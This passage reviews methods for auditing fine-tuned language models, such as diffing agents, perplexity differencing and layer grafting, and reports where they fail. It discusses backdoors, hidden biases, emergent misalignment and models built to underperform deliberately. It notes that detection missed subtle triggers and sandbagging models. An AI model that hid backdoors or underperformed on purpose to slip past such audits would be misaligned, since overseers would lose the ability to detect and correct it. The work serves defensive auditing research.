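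One hypothesis about a Qwen2.5-7B model trained to give risky financial advice was that it gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. This hypothesis was 100% accurate, meaning that whenever the judge detected such advice, it came from the fine-tuned model. But the judge detected it on only 3.4% of the new prompts, or about 17 of the 500, so a smaller prompt set could easily have missed the behavior. A rival method, which ran the answers through a separate model with a sparse dictionary, performed about as well but tended to describe details of wording.

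Comparing outputs also works on ordinary updates. Kempf and colleagues found that a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used tables more often than the stable version. A direct count confirmed this, finding tables in 13.9% of the preview's answers and 0.7% of the stable version's. The researchers do not consider the method tested well enough to serve as a safety audit by itself.

Diff Mining needs only the models' logits on a fixed set of texts, not their written answers. Kocher and colleagues applied it to a 70-billion-parameter version of the model with 52 hidden biases, and the method's list of boosted tokens included words related to at least a third of the biases. For example, "chocolate" matched a supposed preference for recipes that contain it. The results depend on which texts are used. Spanish or multilingual text produced color words that matched a bias about answers in Spanish, while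 mathematics problems produced tokens related to a bias about probabilities.

An auditor who sees a related word such as "chocolate" learns which subject to investigate, but not how the model's behavior on that subject is biased. Some of the matches, such as "math" and "Tech", are so general that they could arise by chance when there are 52 biases to match. Running Diff Mining on an unrelated fine-tune and counting its matches to the same 52 biases would show how many matches to expect by chance.

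At least one developer has included logit amplification, which combines the models' outputs rather than their weights, in its published evaluations. Kocher and colleagues cite a section on it in Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In perplexity differencing, the auditor gives a fine-tuned model about 10,000 fragments of three tokens each and has it continue each one for up to 100 tokens. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. The auditor ranks the continuations by how much more predictable they are to the fine-tuned model than to a reference model, then reads the highest-ranked ones.

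In the developers' tests on 76 model organisms with 0.5 to 70 billion weights, the method's top-ranked texts revealed the trained behavior in the great majority. The reported counts use the most revealing settings for each organism, which an auditor wouldn't know in advance. On AuditBench, an agent that could read the top-ranked texts had an average detection rate of 73%, higher than with any of the benchmark's earlier tools. A reference model from an unrelated family worked nearly as well as the true base model.

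The approach failed on models from the UK AI Security Institute that deliberately underperform on certain tests. For one of them, the top-ranked texts showed only a distracting habit of using double negatives. The cat-preference model was almost as difficult. Only one text revealed its preference, and only in one configuration.

Google DeepMind uses an agent that writes its own prompts. The agent can take up to ten turns, can request up to five answers per prompt from each model, and must report no difference if its hypotheses fail. Given 50 different starting prompts for each pair of Gemini models, it produced nearly 50 findings per pair. In one pair, it found that one model often added suicide-helpline details when refusing requests about weapons, while the other did so only when a request mentioned self-harm. Spot checks supported the findings, and comparisons of identical models produced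 few false alarms.

The agent was much better at identifying a behavior than at identifying when it appears. In one test, a hidden instruction made a model reply in French to prompts of fewer than 30 words, and the agent worked out both the language and the approximate length. When a hidden instruction applied only to prompts with spelling errors, which none of the starting prompts contained, at least one run reported an unrelated difference instead. An auditor looking for backdoors would need help finding these triggers. On subtle changes, though, the agent, which could question two models, almost always did better than a similar agent that could question only one.

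All three methods that judge a model by what it writes failed on one model organism, a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume that the user is a woman. Kempf and colleagues found only side effects of its training, such as shorter answers, and later established that the assumption never appeared explicitly in their data. The agent from Google DeepMind also found only side effects. None of the top 100 texts from perplexity differencing gave a clear signal. Weight hybrids wouldn't have helped on these prompts either, because restoring a layer can't remove a behavior that the fine-tuned model doesn't show.

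### Whether the results carry over to real models

Most of the success rates come from model organisms, which are probably easier to audit than real models. Minder and colleagues had found that narrow training leaves unusually clear traces in activations, and that these fade when the training data includes unrelated text. Perplexity differencing revealed a similar weakness in the models' outputs, since it often recovered a backdoor's response without the trigger, which a well-hidden backdoor would not allow. A high score on such models shows that a method can detect poorly hidden behavior, but gives little reason to expect the same score when the behavior is well hidden or the model has been through months of varied training.

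Organisms also differ from their base models in unintended ways. Ciaperoni and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B about 93 urgent medical situations, then repeated each question with the added words "but it's probably something serious". The original model recommended urgent care more often after this addition, while a version trained on bad medical advice hardly responded to it. A placebo version, trained on creative writing with the same LoRA settings, didn't respond significantly either. Without the placebo, they would have attributed the weak response to the medical data, which may not have caused it.

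The training method can change the behavior itself. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same 6,000 examples of insecure code with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. On questions unrelated to code, the LoRA versions of the chat model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time and the fully fine-tuned versions 0.3%, with 3,200 answers for each. LoRA also moved the activations toward misalignment along a direction associated with misaligned answers, while full fine-tuning moved them away from misalignment.

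These results don't mean that full fine-tuning is generally safer. After full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, about 22% of the model's answers were misaligned. One of five LoRA runs on insecure code showed almost no misalignment, as did LoRA versions of the 7- and 14-billion-weight models. On a separate set of texts, both methods moved the chat model away from misalignment, though full fine-tuning still moved it further.

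Methods tested on LoRA models need a new test on fully fine-tuned ones before an auditor can rely on them there. Drake and Eberstadt tried to recreate the misalignment from a low-rank part of the full fine-tuning update. The misalignment rate rose slightly, but it rose just as much in a control model trained on secure code, so the result was inconclusive. It adds to doubts that rank truncation will work on full fine-tunes.

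Probe results from a hybrid's internals may also be a poor guide to its behavior. In *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, Sigrist and Waldis (2025) merged the Instruct version of Qwen2.5-7B with its Math and Coder versions. They used probes to measure how much linguistic information, such as grammar, the last layer contained. Some merged models contained more of this information than either parent, but most merged models scored between or below their parents on benchmarks. The strongest correlations between probe results and benchmark scores were only 0.14 to 0.33.

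The study covers one model family and one layer, and auditors do not usually care about properties like linguistic information. It still supports the view that an auditor should judge a hybrid by its outputs, even if its activations look normal.

### Where a change is and where to edit

Developers who locate a change will usually want to undo it, but research on factual knowledge gives reasons to doubt that a successful repair proves the location was right. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), researchers located 652 facts in the model GPT-J. For each fact, they disturbed the name of its subject, copied in undisturbed internal values across a window of five neighboring layers, and measured how far the correct answer recovered. They then rewrote the fact by editing the weights of one layer.

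The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the location results raised this to only 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, edits worked slightly less well for facts that appeared to be stored there (correlation −0.13). Edits succeeded in nearly every layer tested except the last, with an average score above 96%, so a successful edit is very little evidence of where the fact was stored.

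*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that follow-up studies on more models reached the same conclusion. But the mismatch isn't universal. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that fill in missing words instead of writing from left to right, and found that the layers where tracing located facts closely matched the best layers to edit in one model (correlation 0.98) but not in the other (0.33). *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026), which studied facts that change over time, found that in four models a fixed correction to the internal values worked better at layers where patching had less effect.

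Retraining only the located layers is no more predictable. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) used human corrections to retrain AI agents from five model families, either in every layer or only in the layers identified as causing the failures. The results were mixed, and both of the paper's rules for predicting when local training would work failed when tested on other families.

Asiaee explains why locating a change and retraining it are separate problems. Suppose copying activations at some components makes the base model behave like the fine-tuned one. Asiaee proves that some version of the base model, trained only near those components, then satisfies

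loss_local ≤ loss_fine-tuned + L · (δ_patch + ε_approx)

Here L limits how quickly the loss can change with the outputs. δ_patch is the average distance between the outputs of the patched and fine-tuned models, so it is small if the auditor has found the right components. ε_approx is the distance between the outputs of the locally trained and patched models, and it can be large even when δ_patch is zero, because a small update may not be able to produce the values that patching inserts.

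*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) gives the strongest warning against treating a successful repair as evidence of where a behavior is located. Earlier work had made a 7-billion-weight model more truthful by adding a direction to 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, chosen because probes could predict truthfulness from them. When Wang and Veitch repeated this with random heads, the chosen heads worked clearly better. But when they trained the best possible edit for each set, the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as training the output matrices of every attention layer, and so did many random sets of 16. They also edited 24 random heads one at a time, and five were as effective as the full training.

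Restoration and grafting are less exposed to this problem, because the weights already exist and no optimizer can adjust them to fit the test. Much of the risk returns when a search chooses which weights to swap from a very large number of options. The search that found the 17 heads had some of this freedom, but the comparison set was drawn at random. A fairer control would be to rerun the same search with the 17 heads excluded and check whether it finds another set that works equally well.

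Even a direction that clearly contributes to a behavior can be a bad target for steering during training. Drake and Eberstadt cut a model's misaligned answers from 21% to 10% by removing the misalignment direction from its activations. But steering away from the same direction during training on bad medical advice raised misaligned answers from about 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter model and from about 24% to 50% in the 7-billion-parameter one.

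### What the audit should report

Ciaperoni and colleagues propose ten standards for explaining a change between checkpoints. Both checkpoints should be tested with the same prompts and measurements. The explanation should locate the change and focus on differences connected to the behavior. It should hold across paraphrased prompts and repeated training runs, and a placebo fine-tune should show that it is specific to the training under investigation. Interventions should be used to test the cause and to find a way to reverse the change with few side effects. The report should also establish when during training the change appeared, link each claim to its data and settings, and separate correlations from causal results. An auditor with access only to outputs can still meet many of these standards, but will have much weaker evidence about location and cause.

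One model report covers Qwen2.5-0.5B fine-tuned on bad medical advice. After fine-tuning, the share of urgent cases in which the model recommended immediate care fell from 29.0% to 10.8%. A control model fine-tuned on correct advice did so in 36.6% of cases, which was not significantly different from the original. Copying the original model's internal values into the badly advised model at layer 22 of 24 raised its rate to 22.6%. Doing the same at layer 3 had no significant effect.

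The report correctly concludes that layer 22 is causally involved, but readers could easily misread this to mean that training made the important change there. If the copy covers every token, it is equivalent to a hybrid with the original weights in the first 22 layers and the fine-tuned weights in the last two. The recovery then shows only that changes somewhere in those 22 layers matter. The copy at layer 3 isn't a matched control because it restores only three layers. Restoring equal groups of layers one at a time would give a much better idea of where the important changes are.

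The choice of measure also affects whether a repair looks complete. The patched model recovered only about two-thirds of the drop in the rate of urgent-care recommendations, yet a language model judging overall safety scored it at 3.73 out of 5, above the original's 3.57. Since the recommendation rate defined the change, the repair should be judged by that rate.

### An order for the audit

It makes sense to start with the methods that take little effort and can find unexpected changes, and to leave the hybrids until there is a behavior to locate. An auditor who can see only outputs has to stop after the second step below, which may be enough to decide whether to release a model. The claims in the last column assume that the controls behaved as expected. If the first step finds nothing, the auditor can claim only that these methods found no change with these prompts.

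| Step | What the auditor does | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search | Run a diffing agent and a method based on logits or perplexity. If they find little, compare activations. | These behaviors may have changed. |
| 2. Confirm | Choose a measure and a threshold, then test both checkpoints on new prompts in the same format. Add a placebo fine-tune if possible. | The behavior differs between the checkpoints. With a placebo, the content of the training data explains the difference. |
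| 3. Sweep | Test hybrids along the line between the checkpoints, on the behavior and on unrelated tasks. | The two checkpoints can be mixed, and the behavior needs about this much of the whole change. |
| 4. Restore and graft | Swap groups of layers in both directions, with equal groups at other depths as controls. | The change in these layers is needed, or enough, with the other weights as they were. |
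| 5. Combine | Run the four-model comparison on the most important groups. | The groups act separately, or the effect of one depends on the other. |
| 6. Narrow down | Swap heads, neurons or token positions within those groups, and copy activations to follow the signal. | Weight swaps show which components hold part of the change. Copied activations show which ones pass on its effects. |
| 7. Repair | Restore the suspected weights, read the written answers, test unrelated skills, and repeat the first step on the repaired model. | This repair reduces the behavior on prompts like these, at a known cost to other skills. |
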